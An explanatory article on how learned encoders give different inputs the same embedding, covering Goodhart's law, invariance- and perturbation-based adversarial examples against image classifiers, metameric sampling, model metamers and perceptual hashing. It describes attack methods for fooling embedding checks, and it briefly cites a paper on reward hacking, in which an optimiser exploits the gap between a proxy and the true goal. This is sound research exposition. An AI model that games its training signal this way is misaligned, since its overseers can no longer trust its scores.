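# Goodhart's law in learned representations: inputs with the same encoding and a different meaning

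## How an encoder decides what counts as the same

An encoder is a function, learned from data, that turns an input such as a picture, a sentence or a sound into a list of numbers called an embedding (also an encoding, or latent code). Inputs with nearly the same embedding count as alike. Photo libraries use this to find duplicates, border gates to compare a face with a passport photo, and search engines to match a question to a page. The comparison takes little computation and is usually right, but it fails when two inputs that people judge different receive the same embedding, or embeddings so close that the system treats them as one. Such a pair is called a collision. Some collisions are accidents, but people who would gain from one can also search for it. Research on that search draws on machine learning, computer security and Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that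 a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise against it.

### Embedding, similarity and threshold

A photo app that offers to delete duplicates can run each photo through an encoder and compare the embeddings. Comparing pixels would miss a brightened copy, which differs from the original in nearly every pixel. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers. In a simplified example with only two, a photo of a dog on a beach gets (3, 4), its brightened copy gets (4, 3), and a photo of a receipt gets (4, −3).

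The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the dog and its copy it is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and for the dog and the receipt it is (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0. If the app has a similarity threshold of 0.9, it reports only the first pair as duplicates. This is an embedding check, a rule that accepts, rejects or matches an input by its embedding alone.

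Engineers set the threshold by trying it on sample pairs. A high threshold misses real duplicates, and a low one deletes photos the owner wanted. No setting avoids both errors if some unrelated photo lies closer to the dog photo than a real copy does. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input lies closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input with another label. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the labelling task perfectly, since anyone who had one could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. There is therefore reason to expect an encoder to place some unrelated photos closer together than real copies, and no threshold can correct these mistakes, which depend on the encoder's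 training.

### What three kinds of training reward

An encoder learns which inputs to treat as the same through training, without being given a definition of sameness. Training adjusts the encoder's internal numbers, called weights, until a score called the training objective stops improving on the training data. Three families of objective are widely used, and in each, some differences between inputs don't affect the score. An encoder may still preserve those differences by chance or because of its architecture, but training doesn't reward it for doing so.

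Ordinary classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss. The last layer turns the embedding into a probability for each label, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability: 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 0.01 if it is 0.99. If an encoder is trained to name dog breeds, recording which individual poodle is in the picture doesn't lower the loss. Neither does recording more evidence for "poodle" once one cue has settled the label.

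Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, put this in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They split a network's output into a part z₁ that the classifier reads and a remainder z₂ that it ignores. What the input x tells about the label y is then

I(y; x) = I(y; z₁) + I(y; z₂ | z₁).

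Cross-entropy training raises the first term. Once z₁ determines the label on every training picture, the second term is zero and the loss is at its minimum, even if z₂ still contains the shape a person would use to recognise the object. For example, if every boat in the training set floats on water, an encoder can do well on the label "boat" by detecting water.

Contrastive objectives need no labels. For each picture, the software makes two altered versions, or views, and training pulls their embeddings together while pushing the embeddings of other pictures away. In SimCLR, the method of *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), the alterations are a random crop, a random colour distortion and a blur. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) gives the settings for a closely related method: a mirror flip half of the time, a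 crop covering 8% to 100% of the picture, and random shifts in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Whoever picks the alterations is in effect choosing which differences the encoder should ignore. For example, a mirror flip turns a road sign that points left into one that points right, and the objective rewards giving the two similar embeddings.

The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, has this form in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026):

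loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two views of one picture, each s⁻ is the similarity to some other picture, and τ, the temperature, sets how much weight the most similar other pictures get. With the numbers from the photo app (0.96 for the copy, 0 for the receipt) and τ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.00007. The encoder may be separating dog from receipt by colour alone, but the loss is already so low that learning the shape of a dog would barely reduce it.

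*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors behind a picture into "content", which the alterations never change, and "style", which they may change. It proves that, under stated assumptions, this sort of training recovers the content and discards the style. But content here means whatever the chosen alterations leave unchanged, which may not be what a user of the encoder cares about.

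Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) show in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that, for any given feature, an encoder that keeps it and one that suppresses it can both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. The proof assumes that feature values are evenly spread, that the number of other pictures grows without limit, and that each feature alone varies enough to fill the whole embedding. Under the last assumption, an encoder can use the whole embedding for one feature without raising its loss, which partly explains why the result does not contradict von Kügelgen and colleagues. Robinson, Sun and colleagues' second proposition is that when a feature has the same value in all the pictures being compared, every encoder that minimises the loss on those comparisons suppresses that feature.

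Robinson and colleagues then tested whether this happens in practice by training 33 encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Lowering the temperature, which gives hard comparisons more weight, reversed the pattern and reduced accuracy on colour. These are correlations on synthetic images, and the features of real photographs are harder to separate, but they show that a better score on the objective can accompany a less accurate record of what is in the image. A larger embedding may not help. According to *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020), a solution that dropped features because the embedding was too small can remain a point where training settles after the embedding is enlarged, with a loss very close to the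 optimum.

If a later task needs a difference that training discarded, the training objective has to change to preserve it. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) does this for music encoders by adding a separate space for each alteration of interest and training that space to respond to the alteration, so the shared embedding has to retain information about it.

In latent prediction, the third family, a model predicts the embedding of something the encoder's input does not show, such as another view, a hidden patch of the picture, or the next moment of a video. BYOL is an early example. As *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning Using Lightweight Architectures* (2021) describes it, one network receives one view of an image and predicts the embedding that a second network computes from another view. The paper classes BYOL as contrastive learning, although BYOL never compares a picture with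 other pictures. The danger is collapse, in which the encoder maps every input to the same point and so makes every prediction correct. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that BYOL's architecture avoids this because the second network is a slow-moving average of the first, and the prediction error does not adjust it directly.

Even when the encoder doesn't collapse, the objective gives it no reason to keep details that can't be predicted from the visible part. Suppose a video contains a coin toss, and the embedding of the next frame records the result as +1 or −1. The best prediction is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time. An embedding that omits the coin avoids this error. Leaving out unpredictable details is sensible for the leaves of a tree in the wind, and it is one attraction of the method for planners that predict future states as embeddings. It is less sensible when the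 outcome of the toss matters. The objective also gives the encoder no reason to keep a detail that never varies, since predicting it is trivial.

### A toy encoder

A case small enough to work by hand has the same fault. Let each input be a pair of numbers (a, b), say the amount on a cheque in figures and the amount in words. In all the training data a equals b. The encoder keeps only the average:

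f(a, b) = (a + b) / 2.

Averaging the two amounts loses no information on the training data. The cheque (2, 2) gets the embedding 2, and anyone who knows that the amounts agree can rebuild the pair from it. Any label or prediction that depends on the pair can also be computed from the average, so keeping both numbers would not improve any of the three objectives. A test on new cheques would not reveal a problem either, as long as the amounts on those cheques also agreed.

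Now someone writes 4 in figures and 0 in words. The embedding is again 2, as it is for (1, 3) and (100, −96). The pre-image of 2, the set of all inputs that encode to it, is the whole line a + b = 4. An adversary who starts at (2, 2) can add any amount to a and subtract it from b, and an embedding check will never detect the change.

Adding a second slot to the embedding would not fix this by itself. Suppose the slot holds w × (a − b), where w is a learned weight. Since a − b is zero on every training pair, w has no effect on the output, so training provides no signal to adjust it and it stays at its random starting value. Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would drive w toward zero. The problem lies in the data as much as in the encoder. Tramèr and colleagues similarly argue that an image classifier that ignores meaningful changes can fit its training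 set only because the set omits some of the inputs people can label. Jacobsen and colleagues built a version of this problem with real images by adding to each handwritten digit a pixel whose position reveals the correct label.

Adding (4, 0) to the training data, labelled as different from (2, 2), would fix the toy example. But a photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, whereas the cheque has two, so nobody can list all the combinations missing from the training pictures.

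### Two routes to a collision

The forged cheque is an invariance-based adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In the invariance-based kind, the input's meaning changes in a way a person would plainly see, but its embedding stays the same.

There is another way to get a collision, and the leftover weight w shows how. Suppose training never shrank it, and the encoder that came out is

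g(a, b) = (a + b) / 2 + 50 × (a − b).

On honest cheques, g and f agree exactly. Changing (2, 2) to (2.01, 1.99) moves each side by one cent. The average is still 2, but the second term adds 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the embedding is 3, the same as for an honest cheque of (3, 3). This is a perturbation-based adversarial example, because the change is too small to alter the meaning but moves the embedding to that of an unrelated target. Both attacks work because training never fixed how the encoder should respond to a − b. Where it doesn't respond, an adversary can make large changes without affecting the embedding, and where it responds steeply, tiny changes move the embedding a lot.

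Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, carried out the small-change attack on image classifiers. They took a source picture and an unrelated "guide" picture, then searched for an image whose embedding was as close as possible to the guide's, while keeping every pixel within 10 of its source value on the 0 to 255 scale. The result still looked like the source picture. In a trial with 100 random pairs, using embeddings from a late layer of the network CaffeNet, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and the source's label in none.

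The label is a coarse test, so Sabour and colleagues also compared the nearest neighbours of each embedding. The altered image had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as the guide for 71% of pairs in CaffeNet, and for between 72% and 91% in five other networks. These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the encoder's weights. Sabour and colleagues also tested transfer, the success of an attack on an encoder it was not built for. On average, other networks still gave 54% of the images a wrong label, but usually not the guide's.

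A large visible change and a tiny invisible one look like opposite failures. Jacobsen and colleagues show that, with no limit on the size of the change, they lead to the same inputs. Write x* for the adversarial input:

- x* = x₁ + Δ₁, where x* keeps the meaning of x₁ and the model's output changes;
- x* = x₂ + Δ₂, where x* keeps the model's output for x₂ and the meaning changes.

The cheque (2.01, 1.99) fits both descriptions. Compared with (2, 2), it has the same meaning, but its embedding has jumped from 2 to 3. Compared with (3, 3), it has the same embedding, but the amount of money has dropped by a third. Its embedding disagrees with its meaning in both cases, and only the reference point differs. Limiting the size of the change distinguishes the two descriptions again, because the step from (3, 3) is a hundred times as long as the step from (2, 2). Sabour and colleagues limited the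 distance from the source, which corresponds to (2, 2), but not the distance from the guide, which corresponds to (3, 3).

A system that stores the number 3 and receives the number 3 cannot tell which route an attacker took. The attacker's choice of route depends on who else will look at the input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of situations, from attackers whose changes must be invisible to a human viewer to attackers who may submit anything they like. Attackers of the second kind can use any input with the right embedding.

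### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Marilyn Strathern later reworded this as the familiar claim that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats. More precisely, a measure that tracks a goal under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once something optimises the measure itself.

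*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the mechanisms that the term "Goodhart's law" covers. In its setting, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold c. In the same notation, an embedding check has similarity to a stored embedding as M, the similarity threshold as c, and sameness of meaning as G.

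In the regressional variant, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for high M also selects for noise that happens to raise M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. The harm depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. When extreme noise is common enough to give it a power-law tail heavier than G's, the highest values of M go with lower values of G.

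The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches a region where nobody had checked how M relates to G, as with a wind gauge that reads low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between M and G. For example, a teacher who alters test scores does not add to what the pupils know.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two main forms. In adversarial misalignment, the agent knows which measure the regulator will use and selects beforehand, so that the states that pass are those that suit the agent. In the cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a possibly invented story in which a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Some later writers use "adversarial" more loosely. *Cheap Reward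 Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a case adversarial whenever an optimiser exploits the gap between the proxy and the true objective, and counts a model's own training signal as a possible adversary.

Gilmer and colleagues explicitly describe robustness to adversarial examples as one instance of Goodhart's law, in which a metric stops being useful once it becomes a target for optimisation. They add that the problem is not limited to learned functions, since hand-written classifiers are also vulnerable and camouflage deceives people. Evidence for the hand-written case comes from SIFT, a method for describing image patches. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites work by Tatu and colleagues, who could give any two images nearly identical SIFT descriptions by adding adversarial noise. Because engineers designed SIFT without any training, gaps in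 a training set cannot explain that result.

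## Image classifiers that miss a changed label

We can write down every forgery that the cheque encoder accepts because its pre-image is a straight line. A deep image classifier is harder to examine because its layers discard information, so nobody can run them backwards to see which other pictures would have produced the same output. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier that can be run backwards, which let them take the network's output for one photograph and construct a picture of something else that produces the same output.

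### The formal definition

Let F_i(x) be the numbers that a network computes from an input x up to its i-th layer. F(x) is the list of final scores, one per label, known as logits, and D(x) is the label with the highest score. Jacobsen and colleagues define a pre-image at each level:

- layer i: all inputs x* with F_i(x*) = F_i(x);
- logits: all inputs x* with F(x*) = F(x);
- decision: all inputs x* with D(x*) = D(x).

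Each set contains the ones listed before it, because a later layer receives only the output of earlier layers. Two photographs can easily share the label "poodle", but they are much less likely to share all their scores or a whole embedding.

The definition also needs a source of true labels, the oracle o, which in practice is a person. If G stands for F_i, F or D, then x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for x when

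G(x*) = G(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x).

The distance between x and x* can be arbitrarily large. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change to an input "semantic" if it alters the oracle's label and a "nuisance" if it doesn't. For example, moving an object sideways in the frame is a nuisance.

### Joining one picture's scores to another's content

An ordinary classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, reduces the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture to 1,000 logits. In Jacobsen and colleagues' "fully invertible RevNet", every layer has an exact inverse, so the final output has as many numbers as the picture. A small part of that output, z_s, serves as the logits and determines the label. The network does not use the rest, z_n, which Jacobsen and colleagues call the nuisance variables, to classify the picture. Its top guess was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet test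 pictures, close to the 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 28.7% for VGG-19, two common networks.

The attack, which they name metameric sampling, takes one pass backwards through the network:

1. Run picture A through the network and keep its logits, z_s.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep its nuisance variables, z̃_n.
3. Join the two parts and invert: x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n).

Feeding x_met back into the network produces exactly A's logits, because F undoes F⁻¹. The procedure does not determine whether x_met looks like A, B, a blend of the two, or nothing recognisable. On ImageNet it looked like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts, while all 1,000 logits remained those of A. Jacobsen and colleagues could combine practically any visible content with any set of logits.

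B does not get A's scores, so x_met must differ from B in some way that greatly affects the network's output but that a viewer hardly notices. The network is insensitive to the visible content and very sensitive to something else in the picture. As with the cheque (2.01, 1.99), which of these two faults we blame depends on which image we compare x_met with.

To check whether the failure was specific to invertible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 by gradient descent. Starting from various pictures, they adjusted the pixels over 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between each picture's 1,000 logits and A's. As with the invertible network, the pictures kept their own content and took on A's logits, though the match was approximate instead of exact. This is the "feature adversary" attack of Sabour and colleagues without its limit on pixel changes.

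Jacobsen and colleagues measured more directly what the network leaves unused on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a second classifier to identify the digit from only the nuisance variables, the part of the output that the network ignores. This classifier got 0.34% of test digits wrong, slightly fewer than the 0.39% the network got wrong using its own logits.

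### Why cross-entropy permits this, and a loss meant to prevent it

An invertible network loses no information, so everything the picture x tells about the label y is somewhere in z_s and z_n. That total can be counted starting from the ignored part:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

Cross-entropy training raises I(y; z_s) but does nothing to lower I(y; z_n), so z_s and z_n can both contain the same information about the label. This duplication is harmless on ordinary images because the two copies agree. Metameric sampling replaces the copy in z_n and keeps the one in z_s, so the two can disagree.

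Jacobsen and colleagues propose to push I(y; z_n) down. Since the total is fixed, I(y; z_s | z_n) then has to rise, which means that z_s must contain evidence that z_n lacks. Their independence cross-entropy loss does this with the second classifier, q, which reads z_n during training:

min over the network, max over q, of [ −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n) ].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is high when q can predict the label from the nuisance variables. Training improves q's predictions while changing the network so that they fail. A further term encourages z_s and z_n to be statistically independent.

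With the new loss, the error of a classifier on the nuisance variables rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, while the network's own test error hardly changed (0.38%). Swapping nuisance variables now changed a digit's style but not its identity. The loss also reduced errors when a shortcut was removed at test time. On the digit set whose extra pixel gives away the label, removing that pixel led to an error of 57% for an invertible network trained with cross-entropy and 35% for the same network trained with the new loss. In a harder version, each digit class had its own background texture during training and a random one during testing. The errors were 74% and 60%, so most of the failure remained.

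The theorem accompanying the method needs strong assumptions. After training, z_n must hold no information about the label, and it must still hold none after the adversary changes the inputs. On the altered inputs, z_s and z_n together must also give no more information about the label than z_s alone. This condition would fail if each encoded one coin toss and the label depended on whether the coins matched. Under these assumptions, z_s holds all the information about the label that the altered inputs contain. The total is I(y; z_n), which is zero, plus I(y; z_s | z_n), which is at most I(y; z_s). Since I(y; z_s) cannot exceed the total, the two are equal. As printed, the theorem equates I(y; z_s) after the attack with the information about the label in the original data. The proof does not establish that equality, which would be false if the adversary blurred every picture.

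The experiments didn't meet the first condition. Guessing among ten digits gives an error rate of 90%, so a classifier with an error rate of 27.7% still gets a good deal of information about the label from z_n.

The forged cheque shows a more basic limit. Independence cross-entropy can move evidence out of the ignored part of the encoding if the training data contain it, but it cannot make a network use a difference that never occurred in training. An invertible version of the cheque encoder would output the average of the two amounts as z_s and their difference as z_n. On honest cheques the difference is always zero, so it carries no information about the amount and the loss has nothing to correct. The forger then varies the difference, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

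### Making a classifier ignore small changes

Meanwhile, most research on adversarial examples had the opposite aim of making classifiers ignore more changes. The standard method is adversarial training. At each step, software searches for the small change to a training picture that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the changed picture its original label. "Small" means within a distance ε of the original, by one of several measures. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance.

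Tramèr and colleagues examined what this does to invariance-based examples. They use a narrower definition than Jacobsen and colleagues: G is only the final decision, x* must lie within ε of x, and people must recognise x* as some other valid class. Without the distance limit, an attack on the decision would be trivial, because given an image of an 8, any other digit that the classifier misreads as an 8 would count.

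The difficulty they found starts from the distance itself. Written out, their condition for a distance to be aligned with the oracle O is

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

and a distance that breaks it is misaligned. A perfect classifier would supply an aligned distance at once: 0 for two inputs with the same label and 1 for two with different labels. But building one is as hard as classifying perfectly, so no simple formula on pixels is likely to meet the condition. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is barely visible.

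Suppose x₂ is the nearest input with a different label from x, at distance ε*. Because the distance is misaligned with the labels, some x₁ with the same label as x can be further from x than x₂ is. Changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, for example, while sliding the 3 sideways may change many more. A network that ignores changes only up to ε* may still misclassify x₁. If engineers raise the limit enough to cover x₁, the range also includes x₂, and the network gives x₂ the label of x. Adversarial training with that limit rewards this mistake, because it treats every picture within range of a 3 as a 3, including one that people read as a 5.

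*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses extreme cases to illustrate the conflict between ignoring small changes and detecting meaningful ones. A classifier that gives every input the same label is immune to small changes but misses every meaningful one. A less extreme classifier rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying. Rounding removes most changes below about 0.5, which makes the classifier very robust in the ℓ∞ norm, but a 1 and a 4 can become identical if the 4's extra strokes are faint enough.

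They also used an artificial task with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point lies on, but it measures the point's length from only 490 of the coordinates. It still classifies nearly every test point correctly, because the ten missing coordinates usually account for about 2% of the squared length. An adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging the ten unmeasured coordinates, without changing the classifier's answer. For a point on the outer sphere, the adversary can change the answer by shrinking the measured coordinates and enlarging the unmeasured ones to keep the point on its sphere. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a test that used only perturbation-based attacks, the second kind, would reveal no flaw in how the classifier handles the inner sphere.

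### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether trained networks fail in this way by turning MNIST digits into different digits within the limits that defended models are claimed to withstand. For each test digit, their software rotated training digits of other classes by up to 20 degrees, and shifted, sheared and resized them, to find the closest match. For the ℓ0 attack, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and kept only the clusters needed to turn one digit into the other, as judged by a generative network. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ attack, the software moved every pixel towards the target digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

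Forty people then labelled the results, which were mixed with untouched digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The model columns below give the share of successful examples on which each model's label matched the people's.

| Attack | Changed label for people | Undefended ResNet-18 | Binary-ABS | ℓ∞ adversarial training (ε = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
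| ℓ0 | 55% | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% | 16% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – | – |

Binary-ABS is a model designed to resist small changes. By the usual measure, which assumes that no permitted change alters the true label, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 0.4 is 60%. It agreed with people on 8% of the digits that had changed for them. (The adversarially trained model makes no claim about ℓ0 changes or about 0.4, so those entries are not failures of its promise.)

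The most telling case is a certified model, which comes with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 alters its answer. On all 100 of the automated examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. Its answer matched the human label on 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made examples, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and for many of these digits the right answer had changed.

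The table's samples are small. The ℓ∞ row at 0.3 covers 21 digits, so 33% means seven of them. The gap between defended and undefended models also depends on which undefended network is used for comparison. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues reported an undefended baseline that did no better than some of the defended models, agreeing with people on 54% of the successful ℓ0 examples and none of the ℓ∞ ones.

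Tramèr and colleagues' other comparison is firmer, because it holds the architecture fixed and varies only the ε used in training. Networks trained with a larger ε agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even training with ε below 0.1 was worse than no defence. The protection stopped close to the training limit, as a network trained at 0.3 kept 92% accuracy against perturbation-based attacks of 0.3 but only 7% against attacks of 0.4. The harm extended beyond the limit. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance-based changes of 0.3 and above.

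Training of this kind teaches wrong labels, but it does not ruin a network's ordinary accuracy, because MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and the ambiguous shapes between a 3 and a 5 are missing. Tramèr and colleagues add that the cleaned data also contain features that predict the label and are very hard to disturb. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it is a fairly good one, and changes of 0.4 do not remove it.

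In a simplified model, the true feature x₁ is either +½ or −½, and its sign is the label. A second feature, x₂, is either +1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ on nearly all the cleaned data. A change of just over ½ can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, but flipping x₂ takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only x₂ scores almost perfectly, and its output stays the same under any change of up to 0.99. It therefore misses the changed label whenever an adversary flips x₁ within that limit.

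It is less certain how far this applies to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task where models had achieved strong robustness to sizeable changes, and their attack relies on pixel comparisons that make sense for little besides digits. They argue that larger images will show the same trade-off once training can make models robust enough, since a modest ℓ2 change can always cover a small object. They also cite a pattern with an ℓ∞ norm of 16/255 that can make a cat look like a shower curtain, and both are ImageNet labels. For photographs, they give only examples like these and do not measure a failure rate.

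### Training against both kinds of attack

If a network relies on x₂, one remedy is to scramble x₂ during training so that only x₁ predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent on digits by training against an adversary that slightly rotated and shifted each image before adding the worst noise it could find. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than those trained against noise alone, but at large ε they still did worse than an undefended network. Augmentation also requires knowing beforehand which differences are irrelevant, which is what people misjudged when they chose a pixel distance.

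Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) added altered digits to the training set in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm, had ten people label them, and tested on the 100 hand-made ones. Robustness below means accuracy under each kind of attack, judged against people's labels for invariance-based examples.

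| Training | Perturbation-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Perturbation-based examples only | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Perturbation-based, then invariance-based | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the two kinds in sequence did worse on both counts than training on them together, apparently because the second round undid part of the first. The source of the labels also mattered. When the 500 digits kept the labels of the images they came from, further training cut the ordinary network's accuracy on untouched digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

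Rauter and colleagues calculate that the jointly trained network is the best of the four if between 43% and 90% of the attacks are invariance-based. Joint training reduced the damage that perturbation training does, but the network still noticed changed digits less well than a network with no defence, scoring 71% against 80%. The results also fluctuated during training, with 87% and 76% at one earlier point. Rauter and colleagues point to the small number of examples and the single dataset, and call for tests on larger networks.

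### Model metamers

The MNIST results concern a classifier's final label, but an embedding check uses an earlier layer, where adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect. Tramèr and colleagues mention that Engstrom and others found it hard, for robust models, to construct two inputs with different labels and nearly equal logits. They consider this compatible with their own result, because robustness of the final decision implies nothing about the layers before it.

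In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to sort model metamers into 16 categories. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started from white noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the activity matched. They accepted a metamer only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of images and the network gave it the same label as the natural image.

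Metamers from early stages looked like the original. Many from the last stages resembled noise, and people's accuracy on late-stage metamers fell close to chance for all ten standard vision networks tested, though the networks recognised the same images easily. The same happened with four encoders trained without labels, including SimCLR and BYOL, so cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation. Metamers from two networks for recognising spoken words sounded like noise.

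A noise-like image is a collision, but it isn't an invariance-based example in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because people see no other class in it. Much of the difference comes from where the search starts. A search that starts from noise ends near noise. Jacobsen and colleagues' gradient attack used the same kind of search but started from a photograph, and its result still looked like that photograph. An attacker who needs to get past a human viewer would start from a photograph.

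Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision network that Feather and colleagues tried. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural images. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness was not significantly correlated with recognisability (r = 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised one's metamers much better than the other's. A high score for robustness to small changes is therefore poor evidence that an encoder keeps the differences people see.

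*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that fine-tuning two widely used image encoders, CLIP and DINO, for ℓ∞ robustness brought their similarity scores closer to human judgements.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find how much an image can change while a single output unit, such as the one for "cup", responds about as strongly as before. An image generator proposes pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no access to gradients, keeps those that differ most from a reference image at a chosen layer while roughly preserving the unit's response. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, this method found pictures further from the reference, in pixels, than typical ImageNet photographs are from each other, though the unit's response fell by 34%. These pictures are looser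 matches than metamers because only one unit's response has to stay roughly constant.

Twenty-five people classified such pictures more accurately when they came from the network trained for ℓ2 robustness than when they came from a standard one. The advantage was large when the search maximised differences in pixels and smaller when it maximised differences in deep layers. In tests that used other networks as judges, networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness did not show this decline. The largest model in the study, a vision transformer, has 86.6 million parameters, and Tausani and colleagues leave bigger encoders to future work.

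The blind spots also seem to differ from one network to the next. Feather and colleagues found that people could recognise a network's metamers about as well as other networks could, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by matching one image to several networks at once, switching between them every few steps. Late-stage metamers of a single network remained unrecognisable, while those matched to a group could look natural and recognisable. A check that compares embeddings from several unrelated encoders may therefore be harder to fool than a check that uses one. However, an attacker who starts from a chosen wrong picture would be a harder test than these metamers were.

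## Perceptual hashes that match unrelated pictures

Perceptual hashing is an embedding check that many online services already run on their users' pictures. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits computed from a picture, and it should stay the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes, crops or recompresses the picture. Services hash each upload and compare the result with a list of hashes to recognise copies of known pictures, including copyrighted material, terrorist propaganda and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Whoever runs the check needs the list but not the pictures, which matters for CSAM because hardly anyone may legally possess it. After a false match, the service may close the user's account and report the user to the authorities.

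### Perceptual and cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 also turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, but similar files should get unrelated hashes. Changing one bit of the file flips about half of the 256 output bits in no predictable pattern, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. A good cryptographic hash is also collision resistant, meaning that nobody can find two files with the same hash using a feasible amount of computation. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. Collision resistance makes the hash a reliable test of whether a contract has changed since someone signed it. However, the hash can't match a photo to a copy saved at slightly lower quality, because the two files have unrelated hashes.

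*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) describes an ideal perceptual hash. It would give the same hash to any two similar pictures, defined as those within some distance ε of each other, and would give any two dissimilar pictures hashes that look random and agree on about half of their bits.

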